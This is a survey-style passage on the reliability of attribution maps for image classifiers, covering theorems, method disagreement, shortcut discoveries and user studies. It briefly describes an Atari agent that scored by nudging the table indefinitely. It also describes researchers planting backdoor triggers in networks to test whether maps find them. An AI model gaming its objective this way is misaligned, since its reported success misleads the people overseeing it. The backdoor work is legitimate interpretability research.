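To separate the effect of brightness from that of edges, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour encoding, so that 0 meant bright and 1 meant dark, and trained new networks. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks were about as accurate as before. But Gradient SHAP and the epsilon rule now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without the watermark. Integrated gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks. These methods multiply by the pixel values or by their difference from a baseline, so a bright watermark encoded as small numbers gets small scores. Deconvolution and the alpha-beta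 rule still gave the watermarked area more importance, which suggests that they respond mainly to edges.

A companion experiment changed the lightness of entire pictures of animals and vehicles. All of the five methods except deconvolution gave the lightness channel more importance in brightened pictures and less in darkened ones, whether or not lightness had been informative in training.

Clark and colleagues conclude that low-level image properties dominate these maps, and that researchers should re-examine earlier successes where the relevant object also stood out, such as brain lesions that contrast with surrounding tissue. The data support this for maps of absolute scores. But the study discarded the signs of the scores, which were what changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights. In a confounded network, the watermark should raise the score for "dog" fairly consistently,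 whereas in a balanced one its positive and negative scores might cancel. A signed total over the watermark could therefore separate the two networks better than the absolute average did.

A balanced network may also need to compensate for the watermark, which partly covers the animal. In that case, a faithful map would highlight the watermark even though it carries no information about the class. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this, but compensation can't explain the high scores from networks that had not been trained on watermarked images.

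The study ran each method with its default settings on one standard type of convolutional network. It did not include Grad-CAM, LIME or occlusion, so its percentages don't apply to them.

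## 2020 to 2026: mathematical limits on what a map can tell

A pixel's positive share of the class score doesn't mean that brightening the pixel would raise the score. Two functions of a single pixel show why. Let the baseline be 0 and the pixel's value be 1. The first function is f(x) = x. The second, a tent, rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls linearly to 1 at x = 1 and keeps falling beyond that.

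Both functions go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the picture. Since there is only one pixel, every complete method must give it a share of 1 in both cases. But the slopes at x = 1 are 1 and −1, so brightening the pixel raises the first function and lowers the tent.

A pixel can also get a share of zero even when a small change to it would change the output. For example, if a function falls from 0 at x = 0 to −0.5 at x = 0.5 and climbs back to 0 at x = 1, the pixel's share is 0, although the function's slope at the picture (x = 1) is 1.

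### The theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) extended this argument to models whose input images have any number of pixels. Its theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including integrated gradients and SHAP.

They treat the user of a map as someone running a statistical test. The null hypothesis might be that the score rises as pixel j brightens within a distance δ of its current value, and the alternative that the score falls. The user sees only the attribution φ, and rejects the null hypothesis with probability h(φ). Two numbers describe how good the test is:

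Specificity = the minimum of 1 − h(φ) over all models that satisfy the null hypothesis

Sensitivity = the minimum of h(φ) over all models that satisfy the alternative

Both are probabilities of a correct answer, each for the model on which the test does worst. A user who ignores the map and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, and one who always rejects gets 0 and 1. Any such guess has a total of 1. The theorem states that for a complete and linear method

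Specificity ≤ 1 − Sensitivity

so no way of reading the map guarantees more than guessing does. The two functions above show how this happens. Both have φ = 1, so a user who rejects with probability 0.3 when φ = 1 is right at most 70% of the time about the first function and 30% about the tent.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the baseline at least sometimes falls outside the interval around the pixel's current value, as a black baseline does unless the pixel is nearly black. The second is that the possible models are varied enough to combine the local behaviour in question with two linear pieces elsewhere. This second assumption holds for ReLU networks of moderate size but not for linear models, which most attribution methods describe correctly.

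The theorem concerns what a user can infer from an attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, as integrated gradients does. Some later papers misstate it, including one by Sarpong and Commey, which describes it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the plain gradient is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, the gradient perfectly separates models that barely respond to a pixel from models that clearly respond. In terms of the three-pixel example, the theorem shows that a contribution can't be used as a measure of sensitivity. It doesn't show that the shares divide the score incorrectly.

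Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers made this substitution, concluding that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the survival results.

### From the worst case to trained networks

One unusual model is enough to lower the specificity or sensitivity, and the proof uses classifiers that nobody would train. For inputs near the picture, their output depends on only one pixel.

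A less extreme change to a trained network causes a similar problem. Suppose someone adds a term to the class score that is 0 for every real photograph and c for an almost black picture. The network still scores every photograph as before, but with a black baseline the shares for each photograph must add up to c less. Training data contain few black pictures, so training hardly constrains the score for them.

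Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average cases, using the functions f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a comes from a standard normal distribution, and baselines for which the average of xⁿ is between 1/2 and 1. According to their proposition, the attribution at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope for at least a quarter of these functions. This is true if the baseline values average zero, but not for every baseline the proposition allows. For example, with n = 2 and a baseline fixed at 0.8, the attribution is 0.36a − 0.2 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ only if a is between 0.5 and about 0.56, which happens about 2% of the time.

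The researchers used ten networks for each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10). They tested whether attribution methods could predict how a network's output would respond when one feature changed by up to 10% of its range. The methods had to predict whether raising or lowering the feature gave the higher output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method did about as well as guessing.

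The image result has little bearing on how people use maps. Each test concerned a single pixel, and one pixel hardly affects a photograph's classification. With smaller changes, rounding sometimes left the output exactly the same. A watermark or a lesion covers many pixels, and the experiment didn't test whether a map can identify a region.

Their remedy is to define the question precisely and then put it to the model directly. To find out whether a pixel matters, a user can try n random values within δ of the current one and see whether the output ever moves by more than ε. If the output can change at most L times as fast as the pixel, this test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

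1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five evaluations give a sensitivity of 0.92. But the number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 for ten pixels, so trying every combination is infeasible for a whole watermark. A user can still replace the watermark with plausible background and rerun the model, which answers a narrower question that is often the one that matters.

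*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes more broadly that, for a complex model, one explanation of one prediction reveals nothing definite about the decision function unless the developer also asserts that the function is simple or that the explanation is stable for nearby inputs. For example, if the user also knew that the slope is constant from 0 to 1, a share of 1 would rule out the tent.

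### The same function added to every score

Most methods explain the class score rather than the probability. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out a drawback. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding any function g(x) to every class score leaves all the probabilities unchanged:

e^(S_c + g) / Σⱼ e^(Sⱼ + g) = e^(S_c) / Σⱼ e^(Sⱼ)

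However, the gradient of each score changes by the gradient of g. A classifier with two input pixels and two classes is enough to show this.

| | Original | After adding −3x₁ + 5x₂ to both scores |
|---|---|---|
| Score for "cat" | 3x₁ | 5x₂ |
| Score for "dog" | x₁ | −2x₁ + 5x₂ |
| Difference | 2x₁ | 2x₁ |
| Gradient of "cat" | (3, 0) | (0, 5) |

For any given picture, both versions produce the same probabilities, which depend only on pixel 1. But the second version's map for "cat" highlights only pixel 2. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values doesn't fix this, because pixel 1's contribution to the "cat" score is also zero in that version.

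*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this by altering VGG19, a network trained on ImageNet. After the change, maps of the class score tended to highlight the upper left corner whatever the class, while maps of the probability stayed the same. This change was deliberate, but *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two ordinary training runs could also produce networks with the same outputs and very different score gradients.

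Explaining the probability removes g, but the resulting maps fade when the network is nearly certain. They aren't fully reliable either. Srinivas and Fleuret show that a fine enough ripple of height 0.001 could change the training loss by at most 0.001 and still change its gradient by 10. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), CAM methods did better with probabilities and integration-based methods with class scores. The difference between two class scores also cancels g and doesn't flatten out merely because a probability is close to 1, but explaining it shows why the network favors cat over dog rather than why it favors cat.

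Gradient maps of real networks resemble objects, which is surprising if g can be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a class score also roughly measures how typical a picture is of its class, with e^(S_c) proportional to the picture's probability density. The gradient would then point towards more typical pictures and so highlight the object.

They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One network had extra training to make its scores match the density of the data, which lowered its accuracy from 78.01% to 72.20%. Its gradients were better than an ordinary network's at identifying pixels that a network could do without, even when the network being tested was the ordinary one. This suggests that gradient maps partly describe the pictures rather than the network. But a network whose only extra training was a penalty on large gradients also did better than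 the ordinary one, so smoothness may explain the improvement just as well as density.

### Feature leakage

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested whether pixels with large gradients matter more than pixels with small ones. They ranked each picture's pixels by gradient size, trained one network on only the top-ranked pixels and another on the same number of bottom-ranked pixels, and compared the networks' accuracy. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the bottom-ranked pixels gave higher accuracy whenever the researchers kept less than 40% of the picture.

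Like ROAR, this test examines a new network rather than the original one, so Shah and colleagues also built a dataset in which they knew which part of each image determined the class. Each BlockMNIST image stacks two blocks in random order. One is a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other is a square pattern that is the same for both classes. Their networks reached 99.99% accuracy. Blanking out the pattern changed almost none of the predictions, but the gradient maps highlighted both blocks.

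When the digit was always in the top block, the gradients highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues call the original problem feature leakage, because the map for one picture also marks places where the evidence appears in other pictures.

A simpler version explains the mechanism. Let a picture consist of ten numbers, nine of them zero. One of the first five is 1 or −1, and its sign is the label. The score

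S = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

classifies every picture correctly, but its gradient is 1 at all five positions, although only one of them contains anything. Shah and colleagues prove that an idealised, infinitely wide network with one hidden layer can end up with the same pattern: equally large gradients at all five positions and none at the other five.

Weight times value is correct in this case because the empty positions are zero. In the tent example, though, the gradient correctly described the response to small changes.

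The gradient is also correct on BlockMNIST if it is read as a measure of sensitivity. A stroke drawn in the other block might change the score, just as extra ink could turn a two into an eight. But the map doesn't show what the network used in this picture. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from pictures altered to fool it, largely removed the leakage in these experiments. Shah and colleagues leave the reason as an open question.

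### Why methods disagree

A user who tries several methods on one prediction often gets different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods could not be compared directly.

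Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

|top_k(A) ∩ top_k(B)| / k

Rank agreement counts only shared features with the same rank, and sign agreement counts only those with the same sign. In the three-pixel model, pixels 1 and 3 have the two largest weights, while pixels 2 and 3 make the two largest contributions. All three measures therefore equal 1/2 for k = 2, even though the model is linear and both explanations are correct.

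Six methods tested on four datasets often gave conflicting explanations for many kinds of model, including convolutional networks. The researchers then showed 24 data scientists conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explain much of the disagreement. They show that eight methods all approximate the model by a linear one, g, and choose g to minimise

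E_ξ[ ℓ(f, g, x, ξ) ]

where ξ is a random change to the picture x, and ℓ penalises the difference between the two models after that change. Gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients match the model's slopes, while LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion match its outputs. The methods also differ in which changes they consider, and therefore in the neighbourhood over which the approximation holds.

The tent from the beginning gives a different score for different neighbourhoods, if its two sides continue in straight lines.

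| Method | Neighbourhood | Score at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Tiny changes to the picture | −1 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5 | Noisy copies of the picture | about −0.37 |
| Integrated gradients | The line from the baseline to the picture | 1 |
| Occlusion | The pixel visible or hidden | 1 |

Every score is correct for its own neighbourhood. Han and colleagues prove that if a model isn't linear, any linear explanation that fits it well in one neighbourhood fits it badly in another. It is therefore pointless to ask which method is best before choosing a neighbourhood.

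Deng and colleagues assume that only one attribution can be truly faithful, so they infer from the differences between maps that some methods must be unfaithful. Han and colleagues' account gives good reason to doubt that assumption, but it doesn't explain every disagreement. Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation fall outside their framework, so a conflict between Grad-CAM and integrated gradients may have other causes.

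*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This would reduce some confusion for users, but it wouldn't show that the explanations are correct.

### Correlated features and retrained models

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) claims that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is stable if it applies to every model that training might produce. It is complete if it orders every pair of features, whether or not the attributions add up to a particular total.

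The proof is short. Suppose income matters more than debt in one trained credit model, and debt matters more in another. Ranking income first is unfaithful to the second model, and ranking debt first is unfaithful to the first. A single ranking that is unfaithful to neither model must therefore leave the two features tied.

This is correct, but it follows almost directly from the definitions. The substantial claim is that retraining reverses rankings in practice, and the evidence for that comes mainly from tabular data. Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

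The result has little bearing on attribution maps. It concerns the overall importance of a feature in a model, whereas a map scores pixels for one prediction of one model, not its retrained versions. Neighbouring pixels are correlated, and one network might rely on a fire engine's ladder while a retrained version relies on the siren. Different maps for the two networks would then both be faithful.

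Caraker and colleagues' argument that reversals are inevitable also assumes that swapping two features in a model gives another model of the same type. That holds for a fully connected network but generally not for a convolutional one, which applies the same filters everywhere and so can't treat two pixels differently from the rest. For neural networks, they limit their claim to cases where training leaves one dominant feature in each correlated group.

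The paper is a May 2026 preprint by three independent researchers. Its title page names no journal or conference, so there is no sign of peer review. The researchers checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. The check confirms that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold for image models.

They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 separately trained models and reporting ties. For an image classifier, the average would describe which features such networks tend to use rather than which ones the deployed network used.

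## 2016 to 2026: whether maps help people find errors

The theorems limit what someone can infer from a map alone. But a developer can use the highlighted region to guess what the model has learned, then test the guess by editing the picture or collecting new data. Researchers found the best-known errors this way.

### The horse pictures

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 labelled photographs. One was a deep convolutional network. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small greyscale patterns from across the picture as one long list of numbers for a linear classifier. Both recognised horses well on the test pictures.

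For some of these pictures, the deep network's LRP map highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector model's map highlighted the lower left corner, where a tag named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which was distinctive of that class. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the Fisher vector model's accuracy did not reveal the problem.

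Two edits confirmed that the Fisher vector model relied on the tag. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures removed most of that model's evidence for "horse" but barely changed the deep network's output. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari switched the Fisher vector model's answer from "car" to "horse". Lapuschkin and colleagues call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

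The edits are stronger evidence than the map. Clark and colleagues later found that maps highlight a watermark whether or not the network relies on it, so the map could have highlighted the tag even if the model didn't use it. The deep network's map didn't highlight the same tag, which suggests that the tag wasn't highlighted just because it stood out. But the two maps used different LRP rules, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the edits.

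Checking maps one at a time is slow, and it missed another error. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which makes a map for every picture of a class and groups similar maps. A person then inspects the groups. To estimate the number of groups, SpRAy links similar maps and computes the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links. If the maps fell into four groups with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero, so the number of small eigenvalues before a clear gap suggests the number of groups.

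SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector model's maps for horse pictures. Maps in one group highlighted horses and riders, and those in another highlighted hurdles and other things that go with riding. The other two groups highlighted the source tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones.

SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the deep network, which had looked like the sounder of the two models. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others by repeating their border pixels. In pictures of aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it as evidence for "aeroplane". The researchers had missed this when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding.

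The same paper applies LRP to networks that play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. In Pinball, one network scored better than people, but its maps didn't highlight the flippers. The researchers watched the games and saw that the network scored without them, by nudging the table so that the ball passed back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely. On a real machine, a few strong nudges would end the turn.

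The type of map also affected whether a viewer could see the network change its strategy. In Breakout, the network learned to dig a tunnel through the side of a brick wall. The tunnel gained relevance in the LRP maps as training went on, but the gradient maps never highlighted it. They were brightest next to the ball, where moving the ball would have changed the network's output most.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

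Early in the pandemic, several groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) trained a standard convolutional network in the same way. The 408 positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital, so any systematic difference between the two sources also predicted the diagnosis.

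The network did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. Simpler models had the same problem. The loss persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so differing label definitions did not explain it.

To find out what the network relied on, they made maps with expected gradients, Erion and colleagues' version of integrated gradients, and used COVID-negative training X-rays as the baselines. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted laterality markers (letters that show the patient's left or right side), arrows, the edges of the picture and the patient's shoulders.

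DeGrave and colleagues then tested these features. They swapped the laterality markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one. Log odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so the rise multiplied the odds by about a million.

Any swap puts something foreign into an X-ray, so part of the change might have come from the damage. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Their p-value is

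p = (r + 1) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of random patches and r is the number that had a larger effect than the marker. For the positive picture it was 1/1001, so none of the random patches had a larger effect. For the negative picture it was 5/1001, so four did. In another test, they moved a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture, where they tend to be in the positive X-rays. This raised the log odds by 6.57, again more than nearly all random patches did.

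DeGrave and colleagues preferred path methods partly because they thought these methods were guaranteed to give importance to important pixels and to no others. The axioms guarantee less than that, since a pixel can get a share of zero even when a small change to it would change the score. The conclusion about the markers still holds because it is based on the swap.

They also trained a pair of generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. The networks altered the lungs, but they also often added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The classifier's answer reliably flipped on the altered pictures. This shows that the alterations included most of what the classifier used, but it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

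The loss of accuracy in Spain had already shown that something was wrong, and the maps helped show what it was. Maps can also help when accuracy doesn't fall. Patients' positions differed between positive and negative X-rays in both the American and the Spanish data, so a network could use position as a shortcut and still do well at the new hospitals. An external test wouldn't reveal this, but a map that highlights the shoulders could lead someone to check.

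*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports similar maps for another network. They highlight heart monitor wires, tubes and annotations, along with clinically relevant parts of the lungs. The paper describes the wires, tubes and annotations only as possible shortcuts, because maps alone can't establish more than that. Sick patients are more likely to have a breathing tube, so the network may well use it, but a gradient map could also highlight a tube just because its edges are sharp and bright.

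### Planted errors

Success stories don't show how often maps miss an error or suggest one that isn't there, so researchers train networks to have a known fault and check whether the maps reveal it.

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues tested attribution maps on several kinds of fault. The maps could reveal that a network relied on a background that went with the class in the training data, but they did not reliably reveal mislabelled training pictures. When people were asked to use the maps to recognise defective models, they mostly failed and relied on the predicted labels instead. People can spot an obviously wrong label without a map, but they can easily mistake a faulty model for a sound one when its labels are correct.

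In these tests, the researchers knew what the fault was. In a 2022 follow-up, Adebayo and colleagues considered users who don't know which spurious feature to look for. Attribution maps were ineffective at revealing the feature to them, especially when it had no particular place or outline, as with a blurred background. The maps also sometimes suggested that a model relied on a spurious feature when it didn't. So a map may be good for checking whether a model relies on a hospital's watermark, but poor for users who don't already suspect the watermark.

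Casper and colleagues (2023) planted triggers in a network. A trigger is a pattern that makes the network predict a class chosen by the attacker whenever it appears in a picture, so the researchers know which pixels caused the prediction. They ran 16 attribution methods from Captum, a widely used software library, and compared each map with a mask that was 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. Their measure was the average absolute difference

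d = (1/n) · Σ_u |a(u) − m(u)|

where a(u) is the map's score at pixel u, between −1 and 1, m(u) is the mask, and n is the number of pixels.

Most of the 16 methods usually beat an edge detector. But only occlusion, Zeiler and Fergus's sliding-square method, consistently beat a blank map of zeros, and the other 15 almost always did worse.

This result is less damning than it sounds, because the measure is harsh. Suppose a picture has 100 cells and the trigger covers four of them. A blank map is wrong by 1 on those four cells, so d = 0.04. A map that gives the trigger cells 1 and every other cell 0.05 has d = 96 × 0.05/100 = 0.048. It scores worse than the blank map, although anyone who looked at it would find the trigger immediately.

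Casper makes the same objection. A person can learn from a map that the trigger matters even if the map doesn't cover the trigger exactly. He also points out that the blank map is a weak baseline, since a map could beat it by marking a single trigger pixel correctly and leaving the rest at zero. In the example, marking one of the four cells would lower d to 0.03. The measure therefore favors maps that are close to zero nearly everywhere, and occlusion probably benefits because covering a patch far from the trigger hardly affects the prediction. The result is good evidence that most of these maps spread a lot of their score outside the trigger, but it would take an experiment with people to show whether they could still have found the trigger.

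### Accepting or rejecting a label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) ran such an experiment with 320 lay participants in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. Each participant saw a photograph, a ResNet-34's label for it and the network's confidence, and had to decide whether the label was right. Some also saw a map made with Grad-CAM or with extremal perturbation, Fong and colleagues' method of optimising masks.

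Two further groups served as comparisons. One saw a heat map from a program that marks the most eye-catching object in a picture without using the classifier. The other saw the three training pictures of the predicted class that were most similar to the photograph, as measured in the classifier's last convolutional layer. After some practice, each participant answered 40 questions, ten of which were attention checks.

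Half of the participants judged ImageNet pictures of all kinds, and the other half judged pictures of dogs from 120 breeds. For each task, the researchers chose 150 pictures that the network labelled correctly, 150 that it labelled wrongly, and 150 that they had imperceptibly altered to make it fail. The table shows the participants' average accuracy.

| Shown in addition to the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
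|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Heat map that ignores the classifier | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of heat map did not differ significantly, but similar training pictures helped significantly more than Grad-CAM. For dog breeds, people who saw extremal perturbation maps or similar pictures did significantly worse than those who saw nothing extra.

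Two thirds of the labels were wrong, so someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time. The participants did only slightly better than that on ImageNet and worse on dogs. But they didn't know how many labels were wrong, and in ordinary use most labels would be right.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore also estimated the accuracy for unaltered pictures in their natural proportions. A simple rule that accepted every ImageNet label above a certain confidence would be right 80.79% of the time. People who saw only the label and the confidence reached 84.79%, and those who also saw a heat map reached up to 88.77%, the best result for heat maps in the study. However, people beat the rule by 6 to 8 percentage points with all three kinds of heat map, including the kind that ignores the classifier, so much of the benefit can't have come from information about how the network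 decided. A heat map may simply help people find the object they are supposed to judge.

For dogs, the rule was right 81.14% of the time, and people with heat maps did worse. Most people can see that a "caldron" is a pot, but few know how a Gordon setter differs from a mountain dog. A heat map of the dog's body doesn't show the difference, and on the altered pictures it tended to make people accept the wrong breed. Seeing similar training pictures raised people's accuracy to 82.88% on unaltered dogs, but it also made them accept wrong breeds on the altered ones.

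Experience with the methods did not make Grad-CAM more useful. In a small follow-up with machine learning researchers, the five who saw Grad-CAM maps were right 68.00% of the time, and the six who saw similar training pictures were right 76.67% of the time. The size of the difference is uncertain with so few people, but lay participants also did worse with Grad-CAM than with similar training pictures.

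The researchers also checked whether three common automatic scores predicted which maps would help: the pointing game and two measures of overlap with a hand-drawn box. The scores' correlations with people's accuracy were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 in all other cases. These scores measure plausibility, so the result suggests that a map that neatly covers the object doesn't help people much in judging the label.

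Kim and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2022 with HIVE, a framework for testing explanations on people. They tested Grad-CAM and three kinds of classifier with built-in explanations on nearly 1,000 participants. In one task, participants saw four possible predictions for a picture, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct one. The explanations made people more inclined to trust predictions, even wrong ones, but did not differ enough between right and wrong predictions for people to tell them apart. This is not surprising, because Grad-CAM's map for a wrong class often highlights a sensible part of the picture, as it did for the dog in the photograph that a network had classified as an airliner.

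### Predicting the model's answer

Judging a label tests whether a person and a model work well together, but a person can do badly at this and still understand the model. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues tested understanding more directly by asking people to predict the model's answer.

Participants saw five pictures with the model's predictions, and most also saw an explanation of each prediction. They then predicted the model's answers for seven new pictures without explanations. They did this three times with different pictures. Hiding the explanations during the test is important because a map could give away the answer without teaching anyone how the model works. Each person saw only one kind of explanation, so practice with one couldn't affect the results for another.

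The usefulness of a method is the accuracy of people who trained with its maps, divided by the accuracy of people who trained without maps:

Utility = P(correct prediction after training with maps) / P(correct prediction after training without maps)

A value of 1 means that the maps made no difference. The final score summarises this ratio over the three rounds.

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the 723 who passed their checks, divided among three scenarios. In the first, a model used the background to tell huskies from wolves. In the second, a model separated two families of leaves that look alike to a layperson. In the third, a ResNet-50 labelled foxes as kit foxes or red foxes, and half of its answers were wrong. An asterisk marks scores significantly better than those from training without maps.

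| Method | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map that ignores the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The husky result is the strongest evidence in these experiments that maps can help people discover an error. Over the three rounds, participants predicted the biased model's output correctly about 62% of the time without maps and about 82% with Grad-CAM. The map that did not depend on the model did not help, so the benefit came from information about the model rather than from having a picture to study. This is more encouraging than the result from Nguyen and colleagues, where a heat map that did not depend on the classifier did about as well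 as Grad-CAM.

No method helped with the foxes. The best map depended on the scenario: Grad-CAM was the most useful for the huskies but not significantly better than no map for the leaves, and the reverse was true of plain gradients. Grad-CAM's coarse patches are enough to show that a model uses the snow, but perhaps not that it uses the veins of a leaf.

Colin and colleagues then looked for something that could predict usefulness. The deletion score, one of the most common automatic measures of faithfulness, did not predict it. If anything, methods with better deletion scores were slightly less useful. Deletion is a poor proxy for faithfulness, and it favours scattered maps, which are hard for people to read, so this result doesn't show that faithfulness is harmful. Simpler maps, measured by how well they compress as image files, were more useful for the huskies, but simplicity couldn't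 explain why every method failed on the foxes.

The best predictor was how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. If the maps highlight snow for one class and grass for the other, people can see the difference. If the maps highlight the ears of both kinds of fox, people learn that the model uses the ears but not whether it uses their shape, size or colour. Colin and colleagues therefore suggest that an attribution map fails when people need to know what feature the model responds to, not just where it is in the image. This explanation is plausible and fits the results for dog breeds. But the correlation comes from only three scenarios, which differ in many other ways, such as the number of wrong predictions and how familiar the pictures are.

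### From where to what

Two later methods try to supply the missing information by splitting one map into several, each for a different concept.

Concept relevance propagation, by Achtibat and colleagues, modifies LRP. At a hidden layer, it keeps the relevance of one filter, sets the others to zero, and continues the backward pass to the pixels, producing a map of what that filter contributed. To show what the filter responds to, the method displays the pictures in which the filter was most relevant to the prediction, which are not always those that activated it most strongly.

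For a fixed picture, every LRP rule divides relevance in fixed proportions, so the maps for all the filters in a layer add up to the ordinary LRP map. Suppose the ordinary map gives a fox's ear a total relevance of 6. The filter maps may show that 4 comes from a filter whose example pictures all show pointed tips, and 2 from a filter whose examples show reddish fur. But if LRP overrates the ear because of its sharp edges, the filter maps will contain the same error.

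CRAFT, by Fel and colleagues, doesn't assume that each filter stands for one concept. It cuts many pictures of a class into small pieces, records the network's activations for each piece at a layer where they can't be negative, and approximates the table of activations by a product of two smaller tables without negative numbers:

A ≈ U · W

Each row of A holds the activations for one piece of a picture. Each row of W is a concept, meaning a pattern of activations that tend to occur together, and U gives the amount of each concept in each piece. For example, suppose three pieces have these activations.

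| Piece | Activations | Amount of concept 1 | Amount of concept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | (4, 2, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Fur | (0, 1, 3) | 0 | 1 |
| Ear with fur | (4, 3, 3) | 1 | 1 |

Here the concepts are (4, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 3), and the third piece is their sum. The middle filter responds to both, so a map of that filter alone would mix the two. CRAFT estimates how much each concept matters by varying the amount of it and measuring the effect on the class score. It then makes an attribution map for each concept and shows the pieces that contain the most of it.

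The user has to choose the number of concepts and decide what each one means. A group of pieces that all show ears could stand for the shape of an ear or the colour of its fur, so some of the original ambiguity remains. CRAFT was significantly more useful in two of the three scenarios from Colin and colleagues. Fel was also a joint first author of that earlier study, so it would help if an independent group repeated the test. The result supports the idea that people need to know what a model is responding to as well as where it is in the image, but the extra information evidently isn't enough for every task.

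### Radiologists and heat maps

Hospitals are an important place to test attribution maps because doctors have to decide whether to trust a model's prediction about a particular patient. Many medical studies use "explanation" to mean very different things, so not all of their results apply to attribution.

Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared seven attribution methods on chest X-rays in which radiologists had outlined the signs of disease. Grad-CAM generally located disease better than the other methods, but all seven were significantly worse than a separate group of radiologists. The gap was particularly large for small findings and those with complex shapes, so doctors should not use these maps to locate disease. The maps may still have accurately shown what the networks relied on. For example, if a network relied on the marker that labels the left or right side of an X-ray, a faithful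 map would highlight that marker instead of the lungs.

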